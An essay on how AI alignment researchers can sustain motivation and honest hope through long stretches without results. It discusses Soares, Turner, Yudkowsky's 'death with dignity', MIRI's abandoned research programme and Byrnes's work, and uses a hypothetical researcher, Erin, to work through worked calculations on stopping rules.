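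Wentworth goes further in a riff on Kennedy's moon speech, written at the start of 2022, where he calls wanting the challenge "a load-bearing pillar of sanity" in alignment work. He says most people are terrified when they first take the problem seriously and despair when they see how poorly equipped anyone is to solve it, while someone who wants a challenge sees the same facts and thinks they have found a problem worthy of them.

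He labels the piece poetry, and his evidence is the people he has met. Those who enjoy hard problems are also more likely to stay in the field long enough to meet him, so the pattern he sees may come from who stays rather than from enjoyment keeping people sane. One commenter points out that the moon programme had practically unlimited money, which Kennedy's speech doesn't mention.

Wanting a challenge also became a less secure motive in 2026. Wentworth asks why anyone should work on alignment instead of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and answers that people can't walk away from alignment or swap it for an easier problem. But as Moshkovitz's experience suggests, a theorist who mainly wants to be the one to solve a hard problem could suddenly lose that motive if an AI solves it first, while someone who mainly wants the problem solved would be delighted. Wentworth seems to have both motives,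 since he says people who seek a challenge still look for shortcuts so they can solve the problem and move on.

Research on other people gives some support for relying on interest. Amabile told Mind Tools that in the diaries she studied, excitement about the work itself was the most important kind of motivation for creative productivity. But people may also have been excited because their work was going well.

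Doctoral students should be a good comparison for alignment researchers, because they too spend years on uncertain problems. Zhao (2026), in *Academic motivation and burnout among Chinese doctoral students*, surveyed 525 of them online, nearly a third in their fourth year or later. More motivated students reported much less burnout. The link between motivation and resilience, the ability to recover from setbacks, was stronger among more stressed students, although Zhao had expected stress to weaken it.

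The correlation between motivation and burnout was −0.946, which is far too strong to take at face value. Both questionnaires have a reliability of about 0.945, meaning that their own items don't agree perfectly. The usual correction for this is to divide the correlation by the reliability:

−0.946 / 0.945 ≈ −1.00

After the correction, the motivation and burnout questionnaires can't be told apart. Students who agreed that research gives them pleasure were in effect also saying that they weren't burned out. Zhao calls this overlap a central limitation and treats the results as preliminary. The main motivation score also combines interest with career reasons and a clear sense of purpose, so it can't show whether interest protects people better than duty does. Since each student answered only once, it's also unclear whether motivation prevents burnout or burnout reduces motivation.

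### Working without guilt

*Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays by Soares, is for people who get themselves to work by feeling bad when they don't. He wants them to find something they care about and act for its sake instead, because guilt is a poor motivator and often leaves people too miserable to do much.

One of Soares's methods is to question the word "should". On a Sunday afternoon, Erin thinks she should be working on the cameras. Soares would have her drop the "should" and look at the choice itself. Three more hours of work will probably produce nothing, and she will miss a walk with a friend. She may still decide to work, but then she does it for what it might achieve. If she never chooses the cameras when she feels free not to, she has learned something about the project.

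Soares also advises people to decide how good a piece of work needs to be and reach that standard with as little effort as possible. This is easier to apply to a grant report than to the diamond problem, where nobody knows how much effort is enough. A stuck theorist will get more use from his view that a person's mood needn't be as grim as the state of the world. The world may be in danger every day for years, and a mood that tracked the danger would never change or give the person any new information.

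The series is advice from one person's experience, and nobody seems to have tested it on researchers. It might well help Erin stop punishing herself for a week without results. But it can't produce the results, so she could still feel ineffective after the guilt has gone.

### Can interest be cultivated?

A theoretical computer science student who hopes to work at ARC used to believe that people can make themselves excited about many things. The student thought that enjoyment comes mostly from being good at something and acting as if it were exciting, and that people can become good at many things with practice. The student is now less confident of this, because it was harder than expected to become excited about something new, or even to want to be.

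According to self-determination theory, people's interest grows when they feel competent and free to choose what they do, which partly supports the original idea. A new researcher who learns the mathematics and gets a few small results may well come to like a subject that seemed dry. But a period without progress takes away the feeling of competence, so it is a bad time to try to develop an interest from nothing, though an existing interest may survive it.

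People who follow their interest risk drifting toward whatever is pleasant and produces quick results. The same student calculates that if important work does 1,000 times as much good, and dislike halves a person's productivity, the important work still does 500 times as much good. The student then doubts this result, because the numbers are invented and because most of the value may come from a few exceptional successes. Someone who dislikes their subject might be half as productive at routine work and have almost no chance of a breakthrough.

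The sum also leaves out how long people last. Take the five-year research programme from the previous section, which is worth nothing unless somebody finishes it, and ignore the risk that time runs out. Suppose a researcher has a 15% chance of giving up in any year on a problem she loves, and a 40% chance on one she works on only from duty. Her chances of finishing are:

problem she loves: 0.85⁵ ≈ 44%  
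problem she works on from duty: 0.60⁵ ≈ 8%

The duty problem would have to be almost six times as important to be the better choice. These numbers are invented too, but they show that interest can justify choosing a somewhat less important problem, though not one that does nothing for alignment, however long she would persist with it.

People can also look for something they enjoy within a problem they have already judged important. The student cites Christiano as someone who let reasons change his plans. He enjoyed mathematics and theoretical computer science at MIT and expected to make a career of them, then turned to AI because he thought it mattered more. At ARC, he still spends much of his time on theory.

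## Hope without false reassurance

*False reassurance* is comfort that works by making progress, or the chance of success, look better than the evidence shows. Even someone who enjoys a problem wants to know how the work is going. Suppose that in October, after six months on the two cameras, Erin asks her mentor how she is doing, and he would like to cheer her up. Whether his answer is false reassurance depends on what he knows in October. If he says without any grounds that a solution is close, that is false reassurance even if she happens to find one in November.

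Hope can also be based on evidence, in which case it falls when the evidence gets worse. Erin has this kind of hope if her approach handles five of the six cases on her list and she can say what result would make her drop it. An optimistic temperament is a tendency to expect good things in general, so a cheerful person's answer is not evidence about the cameras. Commitment doesn't require expecting success. Erin may think her approach will probably fail but keep working on it because she knows of nothing better and wants somebody to find out whether it works.

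### What to tell someone after six months

"You are nearly there" needs the most evidence. The mentor would have to know roughly what remains, such as one awkward case and a method that has worked on similar ones. Nobody knows that about the two cameras, so this is false reassurance, however kindly he means it. It may also make the winter harder, because if Erin believes she was nearly there in October and has nothing by January, she may conclude that something is wrong with her.

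A mentor can honestly tell a researcher whose project failed, "Most people who try this fail, and what you ruled out is useful," if both claims are true. If most people fail, her failure is only weak evidence about her ability, and he can check the first claim by counting how many people he knows tried and how many failed. The second claim is true only if she ruled out something new. For example, if she showed that a new kind of sensor fails and wrote down why, the next person can skip it. He could check this claim by naming someone who would use her result.

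"I do not know whether this will work" is true of almost any open problem, whether the chance of success is 2% or 90%. If a mentor privately thinks the chance is 2% and says this knowing that the researcher will hear "about even", the mentor misleads the researcher without saying anything untrue. It would be better to say "I don't know, but I would bet heavily against it."

These verdicts follow from the definition. Nobody seems to have studied what mentors tell stuck alignment researchers or how it affects them.

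### The comfort of proving theorems

People can also reassure themselves. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Alex Turner lists the mistakes he made in the last four years of his six-year doctorate. He first worked on *impact measures*, which are meant to stop an AI from causing drastic side effects, such as smashing vases while it cleans a room. He then proved that, in simple mathematical models of decision-making, most goals make it optimal to keep many options open. By the end he had proved 281 theorems, and a leading machine-learning conference had chosen two of his papers as spotlights. He had many units of progress, so for most of this time he wasn't stuck in the sense used here.

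At Berkeley in the summer of 2019, the researcher Daniel Filan suggested that Turner sketch the whole alignment problem. Turner was uncomfortable because he didn't know which difficulties belonged where, and he told himself that he should read more papers first. In the retrospective he calls this "a rationalization, plain and simple". He stayed with problems that had clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good, and he thinks he should have left both of his main topics much earlier.

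Studying comforted him in a similar way. He worked through analysis, geometry and topology partly to catch up with better-known researchers, and he admits he would have felt adrift without a list of things to learn.

One commenter doubts that this was a mistake, because a beginner who is confused by a paper has usually misunderstood it, and trying to learn what productive researchers know is a decent way into a field. Turner told another doubter that he objects to his own reasons for studying, not to the studying itself. He wanted to be like people he admired, the mathematics won him praise, and the praise made him care more about respect and less about alignment.

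His research may also have been more useful than he thinks. Another commenter often shows the power-seeking paper to researchers at Google DeepMind, because they find a formal paper more persuasive than an essay.

### A new reason for hope

In early 2022 Quintin Pope asked Turner why neuroscientists don't stimulate their own reward circuits directly (*wireheading*). They know how reward works, and evolution can't have prepared them for electrodes, yet they still care about their families and their research. If people develop such stable values, perhaps the right training could give an AI stable values too. Pope and Turner developed this idea into *shard theory*, which describes a mind as having many desires that become active in different situations, instead of one fixed goal.

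After a few days Turner noticed that he expected Pope to be broadly right. He hadn't let himself think so, because it seemed that a properly skeptical person wasn't allowed to believe alignment was solvable. He gave Pope's idea about a 5% chance of being a fairly short path to a solution.

Turner then became less optimistic about several older approaches, including eliciting latent knowledge. This puzzled him, since he had no specific new objection to any of them, and giving one approach a 5% chance of working is no reason to lower the chance of another. He suspected that he had been clinging to "but it could work" because he didn't want to admit how confused he was. Once he had a different reason to hope, it was "emotionally safe" to admit how little hope he had for the rest.

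Turner later wrote in the comments that he had indeed been deluding himself, but also that the usual terms for describing those approaches had stopped making sense to him as he came to understand the problem better. Better understanding would be a fair reason to think less of the approaches, but excitement about a new idea can also make older ones look worse. Turner had only his own memory to go on, and a person can't easily tell by introspection which of these causes mattered most.

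If his account is right, he was too hopeful about the old approaches because the truth would have hurt, and too doubtful about the new one because hope would have looked naive.

The new hope, shard theory, had a mixed history. Turner worked on it for most of 2022, then moved to experiments, partly because AI was advancing quickly and partly because he was tired of arguing online. He later wrote that he had got stuck and burned out before getting past the basics. He now says on his LessWrong profile that he doesn't use the site much.

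In October 2024 he still thought the theory broadly correct, though he found it a less natural fit for chatbots than for AI agents. He wished he had called it a "frame" and listed its claims one by one, which would have made mistakes easier to spot. He was proud of his theorems but sometimes fantasized about retracting the main power-seeking paper in case it misled people about how trained systems behave.

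Others are less enthusiastic about shard theory. One person replying in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* calls it "dangerously incomplete" and expects smarter systems to end up with a single goal or a settled set of goals. Nobody has found a short path from shard theory to a solution. That doesn't prove Turner's 5% was too high, because a 5% chance fails 19 times out of 20.

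Even this slight hope apparently let him look honestly at the older approaches. People have more reason to avoid examining the approach they are working on when it is their only hope.

### Working on a plan that will probably fail

People would be less afraid to examine a plan if they needed less hope to work. In *Fighting without hope*, Akash (2023) distinguishes *epistemic hope*, the belief that a plan is likely to work, from *emotional hope*, a good feeling about the plan, and separates both from effort. One person who gives a plan less than a 10% chance of working may still be excited by it and proud of their colleagues. Another with the same estimate may be disappointed in themselves and everyone around them, yet work just as hard. Akash has felt both ways and concludes that people can lose faith in a plan and keep working.

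The evidence comes from Akash's own experience, some acquaintances, and MIRI, which had been trying for over a decade. MIRI's later retreat from research doesn't count against this, since an organization can change its methods and still be trying.

Akash lists what helps in low moments: admirable colleagues, fictional characters who face long odds with resolve, the curiosity they felt when they first learned about the risk, and the thought that even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth a lot. In the replies, a health worker in rural Uganda recommends gratitude, prayer, meditation and a board game with his wife. Another reader learned to cope by going through an existential crisis, but hesitates to recommend it and says it took a few years. A third puts the chance of success below 1% based on their own model of the world, but doesn't trust the model much and finds that doubt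 close to hope.

Commitment without hope avoids false reassurance, but it can keep someone on a bad plan. Akash mentions that people may keep trying out of habit or to impress their friends, and neither motive depends on whether the plan is good. If the odds no longer affect whether Erin continues, she may stop checking them. Asking whether low motivation is a sign that something is wrong with the plan, as Akash suggests, gives some protection. It would also help Erin to be committed to solving alignment rather than to the two cameras.

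### Counting in bits

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment and should try to "die with dignity". He posted this on April Fool's Day, but *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, notes that he had said most of it on other days too. The phrase sounds like resignation, but Yudkowsky defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, so gaining dignity means improving the odds. If *p* is the chance of survival, then

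log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Doubling the odds always adds one bit:

| Chance before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in log odds | Gain in chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 bit | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 9.5% | 1 bit | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1 bit | 16.7 points |

A researcher who hopes at best to raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% may feel that the work is hardly worth getting up for. Measured in bits of log odds, this is as large an achievement as raising the chance from 50% to 67%. Using log odds doesn't change which of two plans is better, because the plan with the better chance of survival also has the better log odds.

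But it could mislead someone about how much to sacrifice. That depends on the last column, where the same bit is worth about 167 times as much at 50% as at 0.1%. Yudkowsky's behavior fits this. He says he fought hardest when he thought survival was about as likely as not, burned himself out to some degree, and now tries a little less hard.

Yudkowsky warns against assuming something is true just because everyone is dead anyway if it's false. He says people who do this rarely do it only once. Suppose Erin assumes that the two hacks are always separate events, that the AI represents diamonds and hacks in different places, and that further training won't change this. If each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being true, she is preparing for a situation that has a 0.8% chance of being real. He thinks that if unexpected luck does come, the people able to use it will be those who kept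 working on the situation they were really in.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* sensibly defends the odd vocabulary. People who believe nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, and this tendency is hard to change. To start acting again, they can change either their beliefs about the odds or their stated goal. A false belief about the odds will lead them to choose bad plans, but aiming for dignity in Yudkowsky's sense should leave their plans much the same.

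### Is the gloom harmful, or simply wrong?

*Don't die with dignity* accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but objects to his slogan because it reminds the author of terminally ill patients ending their lives. The author prefers "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player works out which cards could still win the game, then plays so as to be ready if one comes up.

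The author adds in the comments that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans. This is a second-hand report about one person, and the author is unsure how large the effect is. One reader of Yudkowsky's post said it had brought them to tears, while another said it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment.

Several commenters see a problem with the card game analogy because a Magic player knows what is in the deck, while a researcher doesn't and could mistake an attractive scheme for a way to win. The author agrees that finding real ways to win comes first, and doesn't currently know of any. Another commenter thinks dignity is the more practical guide because people may still be able to sense which plan is more dignified when every plan seems to have a 0% chance of success.

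All of this assumes that the odds are terrible. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI acknowledged at the time that most people working full-time on alignment thought doom far less likely than he did. Some researchers have since become much more hopeful. Transformer mentions an estimate of the danger that fell from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. It also reports that in 2019 prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn what people value.

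Rohin Shah, who leads general AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, argued for optimism in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. Shah expects people to see problems coming, and thinks they can already make progress on the main challenges, such as overseeing systems more capable than themselves. Wiblin pushed back, and they discussed why success with today's models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones. Shah bases his hope on reasons that people can dispute. A mentor who used it to tell Erin that the two cameras will probably sort themselves out would be going well beyond those reasons.

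People can also be more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. One reader of *Fighting without hope* warns that people can talk themselves into despair through motivated reasoning. Despair can be comforting, since a person who is sure of failure needn't try anything difficult. Social pressure can also encourage pessimism. Turner was afraid of not seeming skeptical enough, and the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey were more hopeful than they thought their colleagues were.

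### Does optimism improve performance?

A mentor who tells Erin she is nearly there probably expects this to help her. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested that expectation on people doing short tasks. In most of the experiments, they told a random half of participants to expect about 70% on a coming test and the other half to expect about 30%. The forecasts were unrelated to ability, so this was close to a direct test of false reassurance. Other people, who knew how the experiment worked, then guessed how well each group had done.

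| Task | Scores after a good and a bad forecast | What other people predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing strangers' ages | 42.7% and 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Mathematics, online | 45.3% and 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Mathematics, in person | 54.4% and 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
| Finding Waldo, out of 12 | 5.57 and 5.29 | 8.14 and 6.08 |

The forecasts changed how well people expected to do, but none of the differences in actual scores was statistically significant. In another mathematics experiment, the group given the bad forecast scored higher (45.0% versus 38.4%), probably because it happened to contain slightly better mathematicians.

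The last task is the most relevant to research because people could decide how long to keep trying. Tenney and colleagues had 310 people look for Waldo, a cartoon character hidden in crowded pictures, and let them give up on any picture. This time the forecast was either that they would beat 75% of other people or that they would finish in the bottom quarter. Those with the good forecast searched for an average of 15.0 minutes, about 21% longer than the others' 12.4 minutes.

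At the other group's rate, they should have found about one more Waldo in the extra two and a half minutes, but they found only 0.28 more, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.3 fewer to nearly 0.9 more. Perhaps they spent the time on pictures they would otherwise have been right to abandon. The study also had no group without a forecast, so the difference in search time may have arisen because good news kept some people searching or because bad news made others quit.

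Tenney and colleagues say it would be reckless to conclude that optimism never helps, because it may lead people to try things they turn out to be good at. Their tasks lasted minutes, and every picture contained a Waldo. Someone who persists with an approach to the two cameras has no guarantee that there is a solution to find.

### Expecting the worst on purpose

Some people do better when nobody cheers them up. *Defensive pessimism* is the strategy of entering a risky situation with low expectations and using the fear of failure as a reason to prepare. *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and Self-Regulation* (Norem, 2008) treats it as a way of managing oneself, like the strategies people use when dieting.

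Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor reported two experiments on setting low expectations to manage anxiety in *Defensive pessimism* (1986). In the first, low expectations sometimes helped people keep their anxiety from becoming debilitating. In the second, interfering with the strategy made its users perform worse, while people whose approach was left alone did not get worse. Telling defensive pessimists that they should do well is one way to interfere. The same encouragement didn't harm optimists.

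In a companion paper, Norem and Cantor (1986) found that optimists made failure easier to take after it happened, while defensive pessimists seemed to have protected themselves beforehand by the way they approached the task. Defensive pessimism may not make people calmer. In a later experiment, defensive pessimists who imagined things going badly felt the most threatened and also took a test more cautiously, which suggests that they used their anxiety without getting rid of it.

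If Erin is a defensive pessimist, telling her "you are nearly there" could harm her even if it were true. It might be better to ask what she expects to go wrong and what she would do about it. But an exam has a set date, and the worrying can stop when it is over. A strategy that works for an exam could become very tiring over a year without results, and nobody seems to have followed defensive pessimists through such a year.

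### The case for an illusion

The best argument for some self-deception is about the field and not about Erin's comfort:

1. Important problems often yield only after many people have tried many unlikely approaches.
2. An honest estimate for any one of these approaches is low.
3. People with low estimates give up sooner, as some of the Waldo searchers may have done.
4. If everyone were accurate, nobody would stay with a long shot long enough to find out whether it works. A few people with too much faith in their ideas would then do everyone else a service.

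The third step is the weakest. Erin could accept a 2% chance, see that the alternatives are no better, and give the approach two years. Yudkowsky and Akash both say that people can work this way, although their evidence is personal and many people may find it harder than they do. The fourth step also holds only if the deluded researchers pick different long shots. If they all fall for the same idea, the field loses years without exploring much.

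Perhaps people could be accurate about their chances when they choose a problem and optimistic once they have started. Tenney and colleagues asked 80 people what someone ought to believe about her chances in a new business. The participants recommended accuracy if she had important decisions to make and optimism if she needed motivation to work hard. That could suit somebody giving a party, who decides once and then does the work.

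A theorist has to decide far more often whether to continue, because the question comes up every time an algorithm in Xu's loop fails. Erin can still spend a morning assuming that her approach works, to see what would follow, and try to refute it after lunch. If she has written down that this is only an assumption, she hasn't deceived herself about its odds of success.

How much a real illusion harms her work depends on what else she could be doing. Suppose it makes her work 21% longer, like the hopeful Waldo searchers, and, generously, that her results increase in proportion. The illusion then helps only if the problem it keeps her on is at least about 83% (1/1.21) as promising as the one she would otherwise have chosen. In alignment, where researchers disagree about which problems matter at all, one direction could easily be five times as promising as another, and working 21% longer on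 the worse one would make up very little of the difference.

Illusions can also last a long time because people tend to avoid whatever might end them. Filan's exercise would have taken Turner perhaps a few days in the summer of 2019. He put it off and didn't admit how little hope he had until the spring of 2022.

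## Deciding whether to persist or stop

Erin started her current approach to the two cameras in April. If she still has no result next April, she will have to decide whether to spend another quarter on it. A year without a result is evidence against an approach, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often a good approach would have produced a result by then, which Erin has probably never estimated.

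### How much an empty year shows

An approach is *sound* here if enough further work on it would solve the problem. Suppose Erin initially gave her approach a 30% chance of being sound. A visible result is a piece of progress, such as handling a case the approach couldn't handle before. Unsound approaches can produce visible results too, because a method can work on several easy cases and go no further.

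Suppose an unsound approach shows a visible result in 10% of quarters and a sound one in 50%. After one silent quarter, the chance that Erin's approach is sound falls to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.19

and after four silent quarters to

(0.3 × 0.5⁴) / (0.3 × 0.5⁴ + 0.7 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.04

But perhaps this is a subject in which even sound approaches show a result in only 15% of quarters. Then the same silence means much less:

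| Silent quarters | Chance of being sound, if sound approaches show results in 50% of quarters | Chance of being sound, if they show results in 15% of quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 19% | 29% |
| 2 | 12% | 28% |
| 4 | 4% | 25% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 21% |

With the 15% figure, the estimate would take more than ten years without progress to fall to 4%. Two colleagues could therefore agree about everything that happened in Erin's year and still disagree about whether she should stop.

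The timing of the estimate matters. If she expected a result every other quarter when she began, but next April tells herself that good work is slow, her estimate rises from 4% to 25% although she has learned nothing new about cameras. If she is tired and wants to leave, she can lower it just as easily.

She may not know the rate. If she gives the 50% and 15% figures equal weight at the start, four quarters without a result leave a 16% chance that the approach is sound. Nearly nine-tenths of that chance comes from the possibility that it is sound but slow. Slowness would explain the lack of results, but it would also be a reason to doubt that the work will be finished in time. If a solution takes six results, an approach that yields one in half of all quarters needs about three years, while one that yields a result in 15% of quarters needs about ten.

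The calculation treats every quarter alike, but progress in real research is uneven. Someone who has to learn a new branch of mathematics may have nothing to show for 18 months and then get several results in a row, so the early lack of results is hardly evidence at all. The rates are also invented, and nobody can look up the right ones because alignment has hardly any approaches that people agree are sound. Erin could ask mathematicians and physicists how long they went without results on problems they later solved, but their answers would leave out everyone who waited just as long and solved nothing.

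### Writing the rule beforehand

A *stopping rule* is a condition, set in advance, under which a researcher will drop or change a line of work. Erin might decide to drop or change her approach unless, by 1 April, it can use something other than the two readings to handle one case in which a single hack controls both cameras. She might guess that a sound approach has an 80% chance of passing this test within a year, and an unsound one a 20% chance. Her 30% estimate that the approach is sound should then fall to about 10% if it fails the test, or rise to about 63% if it passes.

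A colleague could check whether the approach had passed. That makes this rule much better than "I will stop when it looks hopeless," which would make the decision depend on Erin's mood in March.

Whether a 10% chance of success is low enough to stop depends on what else the researcher could work on. She would have reason to leave if an equally important problem had a 30% chance, and reason to stay if everything else looked like 5%. Changing subject also takes months of learning, so a slightly better alternative isn't enough reason to switch.

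Erin should break the rule if she learns something it didn't anticipate. If a proof in January shows that the approach can't work, that is a reason to stop then. A promising idea in the last week of March is harder to judge, because people facing a deadline tend to come up with ideas that seem promising. She could allow herself one extension, with a new test and a new date, and write down the lower estimate she is now starting from.

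The rate of progress to expect from an approach changes as tools improve. AI agents can now do many well-defined calculations, so a lack of results should count more heavily against an approach that consists mostly of such calculations than it would have in 2019. Nobody seems to have tested whether alignment researchers who use stopping rules make better decisions about whether to persist than those who don't.

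### The programme MIRI began in 2017

MIRI kept the details of one large research programme private, but its updates record what its leaders hoped for, how they judged their progress and when they gave up.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes the programme, which had started the year before. Most modern AI learns by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step until the network does well at its task. MIRI's researchers expected a powerful AI built this way to be too opaque to align. They wanted a different foundation, designed from the start so that people could understand the system and aim it at a goal. They wrote software to test their intuitions, and hoped that engineers could speed up work that had previously needed an unusual sort of mathematician.

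The immediate aim was *deconfusion*, which Soares explains as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can avoid that confusion by learning the better concepts that later mathematicians developed.

According to MIRI, nobody involved in the research in 2018 expected it to stall soon, and some hoped it would lead to a way to work on all the basic alignment problems. The researchers kept finding new lines of inquiry and connections between separate ones. While working on the new directions, Soares also stumbled on a solution to the original version of an older MIRI problem. He acknowledged that the evidence of deconfusion was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

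Around the same time, MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless someone made a case for releasing them. Its leaders worried that an insight into alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and researchers said they could think more freely in closed meetings. Soares listed the loss of outside feedback among the drawbacks but expected the policy to speed up the work overall.

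In its fundraising appeal a year later, MIRI (2019) reported slower progress than expected. Soares still had "a sense of steady progress" because he felt less confused each week than the week before. For instance, he and his colleagues would notice that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He had expected more exciting results by then and was disappointed that so much time had gone into clearing up confusion. But he noted that years can pass between sizeable results in such research, and he predicted better results before too long. MIRI planned to add about ten researchers to a team of 20 by the end of 2021.

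In an update from MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was inherently too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. They stopped partly because he thought work that was going too slowly to meet the deadline should be replaced by something with a real chance of arriving in time. Some staff left MIRI, others tried to rescue the programme, and others began looking for new directions.

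### Reading MIRI's decision

People can feel less confused every week even when their approach is unsound. Suppose this happens in 90% of quarters on a sound approach and in 80% on an unsound one. A full year of it should then raise a 30% estimate that the approach is sound to only 41%. If sound approaches show visible results in half of all quarters and unsound ones in a tenth, one such result would raise the same estimate to 68%. Soares's prediction of better results before long was more useful than his sense of progress, because another year could prove the prediction wrong.

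Each of Soares's three possible causes would call for a different response. A team that has carried out a good idea badly should try again in another way. A team with a good idea in a very hard subject needs more years, and a team with a flawed theory should drop it. All three teams would have produced few results, so Soares could not have identified the cause by going longer without results.

The deadline made the diagnosis less urgent. If the subject was too hard or the theory was flawed, the programme wasn't going to deliver in time. A quick rescue was possible only if the cause was bad execution, and some of the staff were attempting one. Soares still had some hope for the theory, but MIRI pointed out that a rescue would take time away from looking for a better plan.

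He had no better plan ready, and MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most other groups' work. Giving up a 5% chance for no chance at all would be foolish. It can still make sense to stop if the old plan takes up the time of the people who would find a better one.

The uncertainty about the cause did make the failure harder to learn from. When an alignment proposal fails, tsvibt advises researchers to draw a very broad conclusion, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X," and then argue against it. This is hard to do without knowing whether the proposal failed or the people did. Outsiders couldn't help much either, because they hadn't seen the work.

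MIRI partly credits the pandemic for the change. Many researchers had moved to shared houses in fairly rural areas, where they found they tested the important questions sooner and changed course more often. They were judging their own productivity in a place they liked, so this is only weak evidence that new surroundings make it easier to let go of an old project.

### After the research stopped

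MIRI spent the next two years looking for something better. MIRI (2024) says it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to communications and governance in 2023, having concluded that research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeats the announcement that public communication and policy had become its top priority. MIRI's leaders had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. This gave them an alternative they preferred, which they had lacked in 2020 when they mainly lost faith in a plan.

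In June 2024 MIRI also parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on a separate, older line of mathematical research. MIRI praised the team's work, but Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such research to yield significant results soon enough.

One reader objected that the point of a halt is to use the extra time, so an organization that campaigns for one should fund the research it would make time for. Someone on MIRI's side replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and was glad the team existed, but its leaders had too little hope in this research to keep paying for it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but concluded after talking to the team that its members would be better off in an organization of their own than in one that didn't believe in their work.

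Abram Demski, who was on the team, continued his research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he says that several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly what he was doing. His main question is when one intelligent system can trust another, including a future version of itself. MIRI's decision to stop and Demski's decision to continue are consistent, because MIRI was comparing his research with a public campaign, while he was comparing it with other work he might do well, given that his skills are in mathematics.

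Highly secret work left Demski feeling somewhat burned out, partly because it was hard to see how it could ever affect the world. He also thinks secrecy slows research down considerably, because nobody outside can react to the work. This contradicts what Soares expected in 2018, and both are judging from experience at the same organization. Demski's point seems stronger for deciding whether to stop. People may well have more ideas when their research is secret, but they have fewer chances to hear that an idea isn't working.

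In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee speaking personally called a large research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. The dates don't quite match the programme that began in 2017, so the employee may have meant its last phase or a later effort. A speculative project can be worth trying and still fail, but anyone can say this about any failure. The employee's claim would be convincing only if someone showed what odds MIRI gave the project when it began. The employee believes that MIRI's internal odds have been fairly accurate, and that small, clear projects have worked out more often than large or vague ones.

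### A problem that took five years

In 2022, Steven Byrnes would have looked like a good candidate for stopping. He wants to know how the brain produces social instincts such as compassion, in case the builders of a future brain-like AI need to give it something similar. As he recounts in *My AGI safety research*, the problem had stumped him since 2019, when he first took an interest in neuroscience. For years he vaguely thought it involved a brief, involuntary simulation of another person's feelings, but he couldn't name a single instinct that would work that way and was confused about how the brain would do it.

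In late 2023 he guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He didn't understand social status well enough to use the guess, so he spent part of early 2024 studying it. Once he had one instinct to explain, he followed many leads. A lot of them were mostly dead ends, but by the end of the year he had proposed a mechanism that also covered compassion and spite. In a later comment under *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he describes this as the point when he first made headway, after the equivalent of several years of full-time work. Before that he had felt as if he were trying to breach a wall, and since then he has mostly been filling in gaps.

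If we count only results on the central question, Byrnes went at least 16 quarters without one. That would have lowered an initial 30% estimate of success to almost zero if sound approaches produce results in half of all quarters, and to about 15% if they do so in 15% of quarters. A strict one-year rule would have ended the project long before it made its first progress on that question.

During those years, though, Byrnes taught himself neuroscience and in 2022 published a 15-part introduction to the safety of brain-like AI. He published his theories as he developed them, and later replaced one part of a series because it was flawed. He was making progress on related questions that he needed for the central one. A stopping rule for such a project should count such results as progress, provided the researcher says in advance why the central problem requires them, since otherwise almost any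 interesting result will qualify.

His case is also weaker evidence for patience than it first appears. People who spend five years on a problem and find nothing have less reason to write a positive review of that time. The mechanism he proposes is still a hypothesis, he calls many of its details hazy, and the judgment that it succeeded is his own. It also answers a question in neuroscience, and when he tried to apply it to alignment in 2025, he found progress much slower because there are plenty of experiments on brains and none on an AI that doesn't exist yet.

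### The psychology of carrying on and giving up

People seem to expect too little from further effort. *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015) reports seven studies of this. In one, summarised by HBR (2015), 24 students spent ten minutes thinking of dishes to serve at Thanksgiving. They predicted they would think of around 10 new ideas in another ten minutes, but came up with around 15.

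According to Lucas and Nordgren, people underestimate the value of persistence because creative thinking feels difficult. In their last study, this feeling also made people less willing to invest in continuing. They later studied the "creative-cliff illusion", the belief that creativity drops off with time. According to beSpacific's *People underestimate the value of persistence for creative performance*, people who believed this more strongly had fewer ideas, but those who do a lot of creative work were less prone to the belief.

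These results suggest that a hard morning doesn't mean Erin has run out of ideas, but they are much weaker evidence about a hard year. Kellogg Insight (2016) notes that it isn't clear whether they hold over hours, days or weeks. The Thanksgiving task also had many possible dishes, and each one counted, whereas the hopeful Waldo searchers had to find one particular figure in each picture and gained very little from their extra minutes.

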